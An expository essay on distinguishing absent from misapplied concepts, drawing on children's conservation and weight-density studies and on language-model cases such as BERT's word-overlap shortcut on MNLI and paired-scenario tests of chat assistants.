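# Telling a missing concept from a misapplied one in learned AI systems

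## The two diagnoses and why one wrong answer fits both

A child or an AI system can get a question wrong for at least two reasons. The learner may lack the concept the question tests, or may have it but answer using a different, more conspicuous one. Developmental psychologists ran into this problem decades before AI researchers did, and both fields have built tests to tell the two cases apart.

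The best-known example comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In the version described in Gelman's (1978) review, *Cognitive Development*, an experimenter lays out ten red checkers and ten blue ones in two parallel rows of equal length, each red checker opposite a blue one. The experimenter asks whether there are as many in one row as in the other, and both five-year-olds and eight-year-olds usually say yes. Then the experimenter spreads out the red checkers. Most eight-year-olds still say yes, as adults would. Younger children now say the longer row has more, an answer that Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) also call typical of preschoolers. Psychologists say these children fail to conserve number. Conservation is the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance or arrangement changes.

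Piaget concluded that the young child lacks a concept of number. That would explain the answer, since a child who cannot think about number can judge only by how the rows look. But a girl who knows that moving checkers does not change how many there are could give the same answer in the same words. She hears the word "more", sees one row sticking out past the other, and compares their lengths.

Number is the target concept here, the one the task is meant to test, and length is the substitute concept, the related one that the child answers by. If no part of the target concept is represented or used in any context, it is an absent concept. The girl's error is different: she has the target concept and uses length in its place, which makes length a misapplied concept. (A child might also have an undifferentiated concept, one that runs number and length together.)

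Researchers call the spread-out row a conflict item, a question on which the target and the substitute lead to different answers. Before the experimenter moves the checkers, the rows match in both number and length, so a correct reply doesn't show which of them the child used. Afterwards the reply does show this, but it doesn't show whether a child who used length also has a concept of number that they didn't apply. Gelman objected that researchers had overlooked this gap. They gave one task to children of different ages and concluded that those who passed had the capacity and those who failed lacked it, which assumed that the task was *the* test of the capacity.

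### A language model with the same problem

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The input, such as a sentence, is represented as lists of numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input. The weights are set automatically during training, when a procedure compares the network's output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples.

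Language models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. Most current models predict the next word; BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned mainly to fill in blanked-out words. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, often for one job.

One such job is to decide whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT for this on MNLI, a standard collection of roughly 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. The resulting model does well on ordinary test pairs, but it also labels "The lawyer saw the actor" as entailing "The actor saw the lawyer".

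*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) names the two explanations. Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, the concept is absent because pretraining left BERT without some of the information it needs about sentence structure, so nothing in the network represents who saw whom. Under the missed connection hypothesis, the concept is misapplied because BERT does extract who saw whom, but fine-tuning gave it too little evidence that entailment depends on this, so it answers by whether the two sentences share their words. Min and colleagues add that both hypotheses may be true of the same network, for different kinds of sentence.

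Training on MNLI can lead a network to predict entailment from shared words. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The first sentence entails the second in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261, so predicting entailment for all of them would be right about nine times in ten. The exceptions provide little training pressure against this rule, because 133 of the 261 have a negation in the first sentence and none in the second, and a crude additional rule about the word "not" can handle those.

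The training data explain why the substitute is attractive, but they don't show whether the target is missing. McCoy and colleagues leaned towards thinking it was present, since earlier work had found that the same pretrained BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. This evidence is suggestive but not proof, because a network could keep track of subjects to get verb endings right without representing who did what. In "The actor was seen by the lawyer", for example, the actor is the subject but the lawyer does the seeing.

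### What counts as having a concept

Both diagnoses depend on what it means to have a concept, and the definition has to fit both children and networks. A workable definition is that a learner has a concept of a property if it has an internal representation that tracks the property across varied cases and can guide behaviour.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a case that illustrates each part of the definition. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the activations of their model Claude 3 Sonnet that grew strong when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern tracked the bridge across varied cases, including its name, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", text in other languages and pictures. It might still have stood for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, so the researchers checked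 that it reached its highest values only when this particular bridge came up. Finally, they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum. When a user then asked Claude about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the pattern could affect what the model wrote and was not merely a by-product of the computation.

Without its behavioural half, the definition would be too broad. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four things people mean by representation: an internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the learner's goals, it may be in a format that later processing can use, and the learner may actually use it. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but the brain must do a lot of processing before that information is in a usable form. Similarly, a network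 that only recorded word order would have all the information needed to work out who saw whom, but would not have worked it out.

The word "can" in the definition also means that a concept must influence behaviour in some context, but need not have influenced the answer in question. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may be useful and in a usable format and still play no causal role in behaviour. If a concept had to guide every answer it was relevant to, nobody could have a concept and fail to apply it, and the case of the girl with the checkers would be impossible by definition.

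### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists describe this gap using the distinction between performance and competence, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate it for machines in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can be present without the other, as when a student performs well by cheating or a knowledgeable student panics and performs badly.

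Some argue that researchers who study language models are much less ready to doubt a bad score than a good one. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), we can conclude from a failure that a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having it. Misapplication is one such explanation, but there are others, some of them mundane. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand how the question is worded. Similarly, a model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter.

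The form of the question can also hide what a language model has learned. One can ask a model which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which comparing probabilities often gave the better result, presumably because judging grammar on request is an extra skill. For this reason, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposed treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), Denning, Guo and colleagues examined the model's activations instead, because a model that has to answer "what is the agent of this sentence?" must understand the word "agent" as well as the sentence. They regard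 activations as closer to competence than anything the model writes.

In Millière and Rathkopf's account, the failure closest to a misapplied concept is what they call mechanistic interference, where a network has a mechanism that solves the problem but another process disrupts it. Their example is a small network that learned addition on a clock face, where the count starts over after a fixed number. The network had formed a general method for any pair of numbers, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering with its results until further training removed them.

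### Shortcuts

In machine learning, a substitute feature that predicts the right answer in training but fails in other conditions is usually called a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Test pictures with the training layout cannot reveal this, however many there are.

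Word overlap is a shortcut in the same sense. In experiments for *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning got about 85% of standard MNLI pairs right. On pairs where the words overlap but the first sentence does not entail the second, it got about 10% right, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping, though results varied widely between training runs.

A score far below chance is good evidence that the network follows the shortcut, but finding a shortcut does not show whether the network also has the target concept. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the apparent colour discrimination disappeared, so the rats seem to have had no hidden competence behind the shortcut.

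Correct answers need the same suspicion. In February 2026 a question went round social media: the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? Four chat assistants recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, note that "drive" would not have been clear evidence of understanding, since a model that always prefers driving gives that answer too. They therefore wrote 100 everyday scenarios in pairs. In one version an unstated requirement, such as having the car with you, calls for the more laborious option; in the other, a small edit removes the requirement. Their measure, selectivity, is

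S = p(A) − p(R),

where p(A) is how often the model picks the laborious option when the requirement applies and p(R) how often it does so when the requirement is gone. A model that ignores the requirement scores 0, whatever its habits. Claude Opus 4.6 was right practically every time the requirement applied, but it also chose the laborious option in 18% of trials where there was no need, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The people who validated the scenarios scored 0.87, a somewhat flattering figure because their own judgements had decided which scenarios to keep.

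Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, in seven models whose probabilities they could read directly, and did the same for a coffee shop. The preference for walking fell with distance along nearly the same curve for both, but the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. Something about the errand therefore affected the models' preference, though in six of the seven a short distance outweighed it. That looks more like a neglected concept than a missing one. But a mere association between car washes and driving would also lower the curve, and the researchers make no claims about what the models compute internally.

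### What hangs on the diagnosis

The two diagnoses call for different repairs. If BERT has no representation of who did what, then, as Min and colleagues reason, it must learn from scratch how each sentence construction bears on entailment. That would take many examples, and learning about one construction would help little with the others. If BERT has the representation but doesn't connect it to the task, a few examples of one construction should be enough to connect them, and the benefit should extend to constructions it wasn't taught. Similarly, one of the two children has to learn what number is, while the other has to learn that the question is about number.

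The two diagnoses also lead to different expectations about new situations. A child without a concept of number should go wrong wherever number matters and no other cue gives the right answer. A child who misapplies length may do well as soon as there are no rows to compare. A language model that lacks who-did-what will show the defect in every task that depends on it, whereas one that missed the connection in fine-tuning may do well on a different task. This difference also matters for safety testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model with a high score on an alignment test may have learned a shallow policy that breaks when conditions change.

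Four kinds of test could separate the cases. Researchers can change the task so that it still requires the target concept but makes the substitute less conspicuous or unavailable. They can teach briefly and look for transfer, which is improvement on kinds of problem they did not teach. Neural networks allow two more tests because, as Barez and colleagues observe, researchers can inspect and alter a network's internal states in a way they cannot with a brain's. They can train a probe, a small classifier, to recover the target concept from the network's activations, which are its internal numbers. They can also intervene by changing the activations that seem to carry one concept or the other and seeing whether the answer changes.

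## Absent, merged or misapplied: Carey's tests of weight and density

A learner who answers wrongly may have a single concept that merges the target concept with another, rather than lacking the target concept or misapplying the other one. Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder sometimes wrote as if young children merged size and weight. Some of the children they interviewed said that popcorn gets heavier when it pops, because it gets bigger. Children also expected a ball of wax to weigh the same as a ball of clay of the same size.

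Smith, Carey and Wiser point out in *On differentiation* (1985) that these answers fit three different states of mind. A child might have no concept of weight and judge by size alone. She might have one concept that merges size and weight. Or she might have two distinct concepts but wrongly believe that bigger things always weigh more, in which case she is misapplying the concept of size. Piaget and Inhelder sometimes described children as merging size and weight and sometimes as thinking the two were proportional. Smith and colleagues object that both descriptions cannot be true of the same child, since believing that two things are proportional requires a separate concept of each.

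No single task can show whether a concept is absent, merged with another or misapplied, so Carey and her colleagues worked out criteria that apply across many tasks. The criteria refer to a concept's components, the separate pieces of its content. A concept of weight, for instance, might include both how heavy a thing is and how heavy it is for its size.

- A concept is absent if the child never applies even one component of it, in any context.
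- A concept is undifferentiated if there is no context in which the child applies its components separately and systematically, and there are some in which she applies both to the same problem, unsystematically, so that an adult finds her answers confused. She also never connects one component alone to some further concept, and has no belief about how the two are related.
- Two concepts are distinct if the child does use them separately and systematically. She may still hold a false belief that links them.

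These criteria all concern how a learner uses a concept, so researchers could in principle apply them to a neural network. The criteria also depart from Piaget, who thought of an undifferentiated concept as a diffuse whole. Smith and colleagues follow the historian of science Thomas Kuhn in holding that such a concept has definite parts, which the learner does not use separately.

### Size and weight

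They tested 78 children: eighteen three-year-olds, eighteen four-year-olds, eighteen five-year-olds, twelve aged six or seven and twelve aged eight or nine. The children aged five and over all went to the same private day school in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Two of the tasks needed no words for size or weight. In one, the child held each of eight cubes and predicted whether it would fit into a box and touch a penny at the bottom. In the other, she predicted whether each of the same cubes would make a foam-rubber bridge collapse and squash the toy alligator under it. After each prediction she could try the cube. Four of the cubes were conflict items, which the researchers call critical items. The small brass and steel cubes weighed 260 and 440 grams, while the large Styrofoam and balsa cubes weighed 42 and 127 grams. The other four were either small and light or large and heavy. In two verbal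 tasks, the child held a pair of cylinders and said whether one was larger, or whether one was heavier.

A child with a merged concept should do worse on the conflict items. On the box task, the children made only 11 errors in 624 answers, spread evenly over both kinds of cube. When asked which cylinder was larger, they made 13 errors in 702 answers, 12 of them on conflict items. This was the only one of the four tasks where conflict items were harder, and Smith and colleagues suspect that a few children took "larger" to mean something like "more".

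The children had more trouble with weight, but not because size interfered. They got 10% of conflict items and 14% of the others wrong on the bridge task, and 14% and 16% on the verbal weight task. Most of the bridge errors involved the small aluminium cube, which felt the heaviest of the light ones, or the small brass cube, which felt the lightest of the heavy ones. A child who drew the line between heavy and light slightly too low or too high would get one of these wrong but not both, and only four of the 38 children who made either error made both. On the verbal task, 89% of the errors were judgments that two cylinders weighed the same, which suggests the children could not feel the difference.

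So even three-year-olds could pick up the same cubes and judge them by size for the box and by weight for the bridge. This separate and systematic use rules out both a merged concept and a missing one.

Piaget and Inhelder's finding still held when Smith and colleagues gave children a piece of steel or aluminium and asked them to choose, from three pieces of the other metal, the one that weighed the same. Children up to the age of seven picked the piece of equal size more often than the one in three expected by chance, and they did the same with wax and clay. Yet they did not seem to believe that size alone determines weight. When an experimenter showed them a large ball of wax and a smaller ball of clay and asked whether one was heavier, 78% wanted to lift the balls before answering, and only 13% made a prediction from size. The children used size as a rough substitute for weight when they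 could not compare the pieces by hand, so the error looks like a misapplied concept. But to choose correctly, a child also needs to know that steel is heavier than aluminium for its size, and most of the younger children showed little grasp of that.

### Weight and density

Density in this study means heaviness for size, and no child had to calculate anything. A child could think about heaviness for size without having a concept of density, because calling anything heavy means comparing it with some standard. A suitcase may be heavy for a child and light for an adult, and a telephone may be heavy compared with other telephones. "Heavy for its size" could be another such standard within a single concept of weight, and the child could use that standard when something brings it to mind.

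The experimenter first taught each child to tell steel from aluminium using pairs of blocks of equal size, most of them covered in yellow paper so that the child could identify the metal only by weight. The child then received ten new covered blocks, one at a time, and put each into a "steel family" or an "aluminium family". The two smallest steel blocks weighed less than the two largest aluminium ones. These four blocks, the conflict items, accounted for 85% of the errors.

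A child who sorts purely by weight puts every block that feels lighter than some cut-off into the aluminium family and every block that feels heavier into the steel family. A child who sorts by density makes no errors, or perhaps one slip on an easy block. Many children fit neither pattern. The table shows one of the mixed patterns that Smith and colleagues describe, with the blocks arranged by how heavy they felt to adults (the smallest aluminium block counts as 1). The last column shows the nearest pattern that sorting purely by weight could produce.

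| Block | Weight (g) | Felt weight | Child's choice | By felt weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium 1 (smallest) | 21 | 1 | aluminium | aluminium |
| Aluminium 2 | 54 | 2.5 | aluminium | aluminium |
| Steel 1 (smallest) | 72 | 4 | steel | aluminium |
| Aluminium 3 | 164 | 6.5 | aluminium | aluminium |
| Steel 2 | 148 | 8.5 | aluminium (wrong) | aluminium |
| Aluminium 4 | 263 | 12.5 | aluminium | aluminium |
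| Aluminium 5 (largest) | 300 | 17 | steel (wrong) | steel |
| Steel 3 | 441 | 21 | steel | steel |
| Steel 4 | 715 | 49 | steel | steel |
| Steel 5 (largest) | 850 | 52.5 | steel | steel |

The child correctly puts the two lightest blocks in the aluminium family, but this doesn't show whether she is using weight or density, since both give the same answer. The next block is the smallest steel one, at only 72 grams. She calls it steel but puts three blocks that feel heavier (Aluminium 3, Steel 2 and Aluminium 4) with the aluminium. No weight cut-off could produce that, so she must have allowed for how small the block was. She makes no such allowance for Steel 2, which is also heavy for its size. Aluminium 4 is a conflict item and she gets it right, but a weight cut-off just above it would give the same answer. Aluminium 5 is above that cut-off, and she calls it steel. The three heaviest blocks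 are steel by either weight or density.

Only one block distinguishes this child from one who sorts by weight alone, and a single correct answer could be a slip. Smith and colleagues could check this across the whole group because the blocks came in different orders, and a small steel block is easier to recognise as heavy for its size just after a small aluminium one. Among children with mixed patterns, the last helpful comparison had come on average 1.8 blocks before a conflict item they sorted correctly, and 3.1 blocks before one they got wrong. Among the pure weight sorters, the averages were almost the same, at 2.4 and 2.5. As a group, at least, the children with mixed patterns were taking size into account some of the time.

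After the sorting, the experimenter put a small steel block in one of the child's hands and a large aluminium block in the other, and asked which was steel. Each child made two of these forced choices, with the same four conflict blocks as before. The next table gives the percentage of children at each age who showed each pattern on the two tasks.

| Age | Sorting: weight | Sorting: mixed | Sorting: density | Forced choice: weight | Forced choice: mixed | Forced choice: density |
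|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61 | 6 | 11 | 83 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | 61 | 33 | 0 | 89 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 28 | 50 | 22 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 58 | 42 | 58 | 8 | 33 |
| 8–9 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 17 | 50 | 33 |

(On the sorting task, 22% of the three-year-olds and 6% of the four-year-olds fitted no pattern.)

Most three- and four-year-olds sorted by weight, at least half of the five- to seven-year-olds had mixed patterns, and density patterns were the most common at eight and nine. The oldest groups were small, however. Six of the twelve eight- and nine-year-olds sorted by density, and three sorted purely by weight, which none of the six- and seven-year-olds had done.

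Children of every age made weight errors almost twice as often on the forced choices as in the sorting task, although the blocks were identical. Smith and colleagues give two likely reasons. A child holding a block in each hand finds the difference in absolute weight hard to ignore. The reasoning is also harder, because she has to see that the large block is heavier but not heavy enough for a steel block of its size. In the sorting task, she could often rely on a simpler inference, that a block about as big as the last one but much heavier must be steel.

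The choice of task could therefore have reversed the diagnosis. Seven of the twelve six- and seven-year-olds judged purely by weight in the forced-choice task, so a researcher who used only that task would have concluded that most of them had no notion of heaviness for size. Yet in the sorting task, every one of them showed some sign of it. Gelman's objection to treating one task as the test of a capacity applies here, where both tasks used the same materials.

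### Merged or misapplied?

A mixed pattern alone does not show that a child has merged weight and density. She might have a separate concept of density but fall back on weight whenever the comparison becomes too difficult, in which case she would be misapplying the concept of weight.

A further task made the comparison easier for anyone who already understood density. The cylinders were uncovered, so children could see which were brass, aluminium or wood. The experimenter first let them lift equal-sized pieces of each material, then asked, for various pairs of cylinders, whether one was made of "a heavier kind of stuff". A child with a concept of density could learn from the equal-sized pieces that brass is the heavier material, and then answer by sight. Among the eight- and nine-year-olds, 75% answered every question correctly, compared with 33% on the forced choices. The younger children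 did no better than before, and mostly named whichever cylinder weighed more. They should have improved too if their only problem had been the difficulty of the comparison.

Density also interfered with children's judgments of weight. Asked which of two cylinders was heavier, some children chose the smaller, denser one although the larger one weighed more. Eleven children showed this kind of pattern, and eight of them also seemed to merge weight and density on the density tasks. Seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session, which presumably had them thinking about heaviness for size. A child who has both concepts and merely finds density hard should not have this problem with weight. Some of the errors may have a simpler cause, since the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, even to adults. But adults who held the same pairs with their eyes closed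 did not find them especially close in weight.

Across the three density tasks, Smith and colleagues found 46 of the 78 children consistent with an undifferentiated concept of weight and density. Eleven seemed to have a separate concept of density, and 21 gave no sign of using heaviness for size. The researchers conclude that density is absent at three and four, merged with weight from five to seven, and distinct by eight or nine. Their count does not fit these ages exactly, because half of the three- and four-year-olds were among the 46. Absence is also the hardest of the three states to establish, because their criterion requires that a child use no component of density in any context, and the researchers could test only a few contexts.

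The ages may not hold for other children either. TERC, an American education research organisation, later used a similar task with brass, aluminium and plastic cylinders. At the start of grade 3, when pupils are about eight, fewer than 20% were consistently correct on the three critical comparisons. By the end of grade 5, the share had risen to only about 30% among pupils without special lessons on matter, and to over 60% among those who had them.

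### Why two concepts might be one

A child can sometimes judge heaviness for size without noticing that it differs from weight. Smith and colleagues explain this by her other beliefs about matter. They interviewed some of the same children and found that three-quarters of the four- to six-year-olds thought a piece of Styrofoam weighed nothing, because it didn't feel as if it weighed anything. Three-quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said it weighed a tiny bit, because everything has to weigh something. In another interview, an experimenter kept halving a block of clay and a lighter block of playdough of the same size. Half of the oldest children insisted that the clay piece would be heavier however small the pieces became, but none of the four-year-olds did.

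For the younger children, then, weight is mainly how heavy a thing feels, and "steel is heavy" is a statement about steel objects, much like "tables are heavy". One concept is enough for such statements. A child needs a separate concept of density only when they begin to think of steel as a material that has weight in every speck.

Susan Carey built a general account of development on cases like this. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, Carey (2000) distinguishes revising a belief from changing a concept. Someone who learns that whales are not fish has revised a belief. A concept changes when a learner splits one into two (differentiation), joins two into one (coalescence), or comes to see a simple property as a relation, as Newton did with weight. On this account, the main obstacle for science teachers is the concepts pupils already have, rather than what they lack.

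Her most striking examples come from biology. In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, Carey (1988) recalls that her three-year-old daughter found it funny that statues aren't alive but you can still see them. The girl's dead grandfather wasn't alive either, and she couldn't see him. Carey argues that for a child of that age, "not alive" covers being dead, inanimate, imaginary and absent. Asked for examples of things that are not alive, preschoolers suggest George Washington or monsters, but never tables or chairs. When a psychologist asks such a child whether the sun is alive, the child answers a different question from the one the psychologist meant, and she may be right given what she means by "alive". Carey borrows Kuhn's term and calls the child's and the adult's concepts locally incommensurable, meaning that nobody can translate certain statements from one set into the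 other without first explaining the terms.

The same three diagnoses come up in the history of science, where the evidence is what people wrote and measured. Heat and temperature are different kinds of quantity. Two cups of water contain twice as much heat as one cup at the same temperature, but if you pour a cup at 80 degrees Fahrenheit into a cup at 100 degrees, you get water at 90 degrees, not 180. Seventeenth-century scientists had not separated the two, and the Scottish chemist Joseph Black generally gets the credit for doing so in the eighteenth century. Semat and Katz's textbook *Physics* (1958) describes the earlier view as a belief that bodies at equal temperatures contain equal amounts of heat. Taken literally, that is a false belief about how two distinct concepts are related.

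Carey thinks the merger went deeper. With Marianne Wiser, she had studied the Academy of Florence, the first group to investigate heat systematically with thermometers. The academicians wrote of a single "degree of heat", which must mean temperature in some passages and amount of heat in others. Black measured the two separately and looked for a relation between them, but the academicians never did. If they had held two concepts and thought them perfectly correlated, they could have written about the correlation. This evidence meets the criteria for an undifferentiated concept more fully than the children's answers do, because it includes the academicians' explanations and experiments, while the children's answers came from a few sessions with blocks.

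Carey later set her account of conceptual change within a wider theory. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) argues that infants start out with some innate concepts as well as perceptions, and that development still includes episodes of qualitative change. She therefore disagrees with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept.

### Fragments instead of concepts

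Carey's criteria assume that a child's concepts belong to something like a theory, in which each has a fairly stable role. Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, disagrees. In *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004) describe intuitive physics as hundreds or thousands of small explanatory ideas, each of which comes to mind in particular situations. One is that more effort brings more result, and another is that things out of balance tend to return to balance. These ideas develop more or less independently and, though not random, don't add up to a theory.

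The two camps have disputed some of the same data. Ioannides and Vosniadou asked 105 children and teenagers, from kindergarten to high school, 27 questions about force, and reported that nearly 90% consistently used one of a few meanings of the word. diSessa and colleagues followed their method closely and could not reproduce this consistency. Their participants also changed their answers in response to features of the situation that the original study had not considered. According to diSessa (2017), in *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm*, another team then applied both groups' coding schemes to data from five countries, and its results agreed with his.

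A more basic objection, from diSessa and colleagues, is that scientific concepts are "undifferentiated" too, in the simple sense that they ignore distinctions that seem obvious to ordinary people. A novice may just divide the world up differently. Smith, Carey and Wiser have a partial answer, because their criteria concern the role a component plays in the child's own thinking, not whether she draws an adult's distinctions. But they knew to look for "heavy" and "heavy for its size" only because adult physics separates weight from density. *What changes in conceptual change?* (diSessa and Sherin, 1998) makes a related complaint, that researchers in this field have seldom said precisely what they take a concept to be.

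The mixed patterns in the sorting task fit diSessa's picture rather well. Perhaps children have no merged concept, only a habit of comparing things of similar size, which a recently handled block can trigger. That would explain why they did better when a helpful comparison had just come up, and why a density task could affect later judgements of weight. Smith and colleagues can explain both findings too, since they expect one component or the other to become more prominent depending on the situation. The results on size and weight don't depend on which account is right, because three-year-olds use size for the box and weight for the bridge whether they have concepts or fragments.

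Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) reply to diSessa that children begin with a fairly coherent framework, and that fragmentation appears when they try to fit school science into it. If so, the youngest children should be the most consistent. They were in the sorting task, in that most three- and four-year-olds consistently sorted by weight and the mixed patterns came later. Defenders of the view that children's knowledge is fragmented could answer that felt weight is the only idea the blocks bring to mind at that age.

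diSessa also describes a case in which intuitive ideas helped students instead of holding them back. Six high-school students had measured how test tubes of water warmed or cooled in a bath, and their teacher asked why the temperature changes quickly at first and slowly later. One boy suggested that liquids "freak out" when they are far from equilibrium and work harder to reach it, then calm down as they get closer. The class took up the idea, gradually dropped the human language, and ended with what physicists call Newton's law of cooling:

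dT/dt = k(Tₐ − T),

where T is the temperature of the water, Tₐ that of its surroundings and k a constant. The rate of change is proportional to the difference in temperature. The students got there within an hour or two and without instruction on the point, using everyday ideas about effort and balance that a theory view would treat as obstacles. diSessa does not claim that such episodes are common. The law as the class stated it also mentions only temperature, so their success does not show that they had separated temperature from heat.

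Taber (2008), in *Conceptual resources for learning science*, takes a middle position, arguing that some of the ideas learners report are stable frameworks, while others are answers made up on the spot with little commitment. Researchers need to find out which they are dealing with, and an obvious way is to repeat the task. Smith, Carey and Wiser gave each child the sorting task once, so nobody knows whether the child who called the smallest steel block steel and the next one aluminium would have done the same a week later.

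## Changing the task: conservation in children and in vision-language models

Smith, Carey and Wiser separated size from weight by giving children different tasks with the same cubes. Researchers have studied conservation in a similar way, keeping the target concept fixed and changing the parts of the task that lead the learner to use a substitute.

One method is to make the learner less likely to rely on the substitute, for instance by giving the child less reason to think that a question about "more" concerns length. Another is to add a second item on which the learner's usual answer is wrong. In either case, a correct answer is evidence of the target concept only if no other cue or habit would produce it.

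Wrong answers are harder to interpret. The learner may still be unable to suppress the substitute, or may never have taken in the relevant feature. A child who can't work out how many checkers are in a row has no number to compare, however well she understands number in general.

### Asking about number without suggesting length

Piaget's experimenter asked the same question before and after spreading out a row of objects or pouring liquid into a taller container. Piaget thought children went wrong because they concentrated on the change and overlooked what had stayed the same. According to a summary in JoVE, a video journal of laboratory methods, critics reply that children may go wrong because of what they think the experimenter wants.

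Suppose a child says that two rows have the same number of counters. An adult then changes the length of one row, plainly on purpose, and repeats the question. Adults don't usually repeat a question after a satisfactory answer, so the child may conclude that her first answer was wrong, or that the adult is now asking about length.

Two experiments published in 1974 tested this idea. In one, Rose and Blank left out the first question. According to a teaching handout by ShortCutsTV (2017), six-year-olds were more likely to answer correctly when asked once than when asked twice.

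McGarrigle and Donaldson kept both questions but changed how the objects were moved. They tested 80 children in Edinburgh, aged between four years two months and six years three months, on conservation of length and number. According to Vaia's *McGarrigle and Donaldson Naughty Teddy*, a set of study notes, every child took part in both conditions. In one, the experimenter deliberately rearranged the objects, as Piaget did. In the other, a teddy bear disturbed them, apparently by accident. JoVE's demonstration of this condition presents the bear as a troublemaker who likes to interfere with the counters and ruin the experiment.

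Only 13 of the 80 children conserved after the deliberate change, but 50 did so after the accidental one. (The figures come from the paper's abstract, which the blog post *Revisiting Piaget* (2014) paraphrases.) Since the same children took both versions, at least 37 passed with the bear and failed without it. One row still stuck out past the other after the bear's change, so the children could have compared lengths just as easily, but they had less reason to think the adult was asking about length. McGarrigle and Donaldson concluded that an experimenter's actions can suggest a different attribute from the one the words refer to. These children seem to have misapplied the concept of length.

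*Conservation of Number Among Four and Five Year Old Children*, a 1968 study of 210 preschool and kindergarten children, also found that the number of children classed as conservers depended on which questions the experimenter asked and how many rearrangements the child saw. Inaccurate assessments were more likely for lower-class children than for middle-class ones.

*The development of conservation of size* points out that "Which is bigger?" can mean "Which looks bigger?" or "Which is really bigger?" Its experiments used illusions to make an object look first larger and then smaller than another. By about age five, most children could distinguish how big an object looked from how big it was.

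Misunderstanding the word "more" does not seem to fully explain the errors, though. Gelman cites a study in which Holland and Palermo found it fairly easy to teach four- and five-year-olds to use "more" and "less" correctly, but success in those lessons was unrelated to the ability to conserve. A child may know what the word means and still misjudge what the adult is asking about.

### Passing without the concept

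In Rose and Blank's experiment and in McGarrigle and Donaldson's, "the same" was the right answer whenever a child was tested for conservation. After the bear disturbed the counters, a child might give that answer without considering whether the number had changed, either because she thinks mischief doesn't matter or because she is repeating her earlier answer. Rose and Blank's result is less open to this objection, since a child who is asked only one question has no earlier answer to repeat. But neither result shows that the children would have noticed a missing counter. Having the bear sometimes take one away would have made a better test.

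Experimenters can also influence the result without meaning to. Mehler and Bever had reported that even two-year-olds conserve number. Gelman describes Hunt's attempt to replicate this with experimenters who had different expectations. The experimenter whom Hunt had told that two-year-olds would do well came closest to reproducing the finding. The same could happen in any study where the person moving the counters knows which version is supposed to be easier.

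Bryant also claimed that young children can judge two sets equal by matching their members one to one, and then conserve. Katz and Beilin disputed this, but they did not run the condition that Bryant's argument mainly depended on, in which no visible cue conflicted with the matching. In 1978 Gelman concluded that efforts to demonstrate early conservation with procedures close to Piaget's were "on shaky ground".

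Gelman's own laboratory used a different procedure. An experimenter let children aged two and a half to five get used to a small set of objects, then secretly changed it. Sometimes the experimenter added or removed objects. At other times the experimenter made the row longer or shorter, changed an object's colour, or swapped an object for one of a different kind. Psychologists call these the "magic" studies because the objects seem to change by themselves.

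When the number had changed, the children noticed and said that somebody must have added or taken something. When the row had only become longer or shorter, they noticed that too, but insisted that the number was still the same. A child who always said "the same" or judged number by length would fail this test. Children at an age when they typically fail Piaget's task can therefore distinguish changes that affect number from changes that don't, so Piaget's conclusion that they lack a concept of number is too strong.

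But Gelman limits the claim to sets of two to five objects. In her account, young children reason about number only when they can establish exactly how many things there are, usually by counting. They have great difficulty using one-to-one matching. An older child can tell that two rows of checkers are equal without counting, because every red checker has a blue one opposite. A four-year-old looking at two rows of ten may have a concept of number but not know how many checkers are in either row, which leaves length as the obvious thing to compare.

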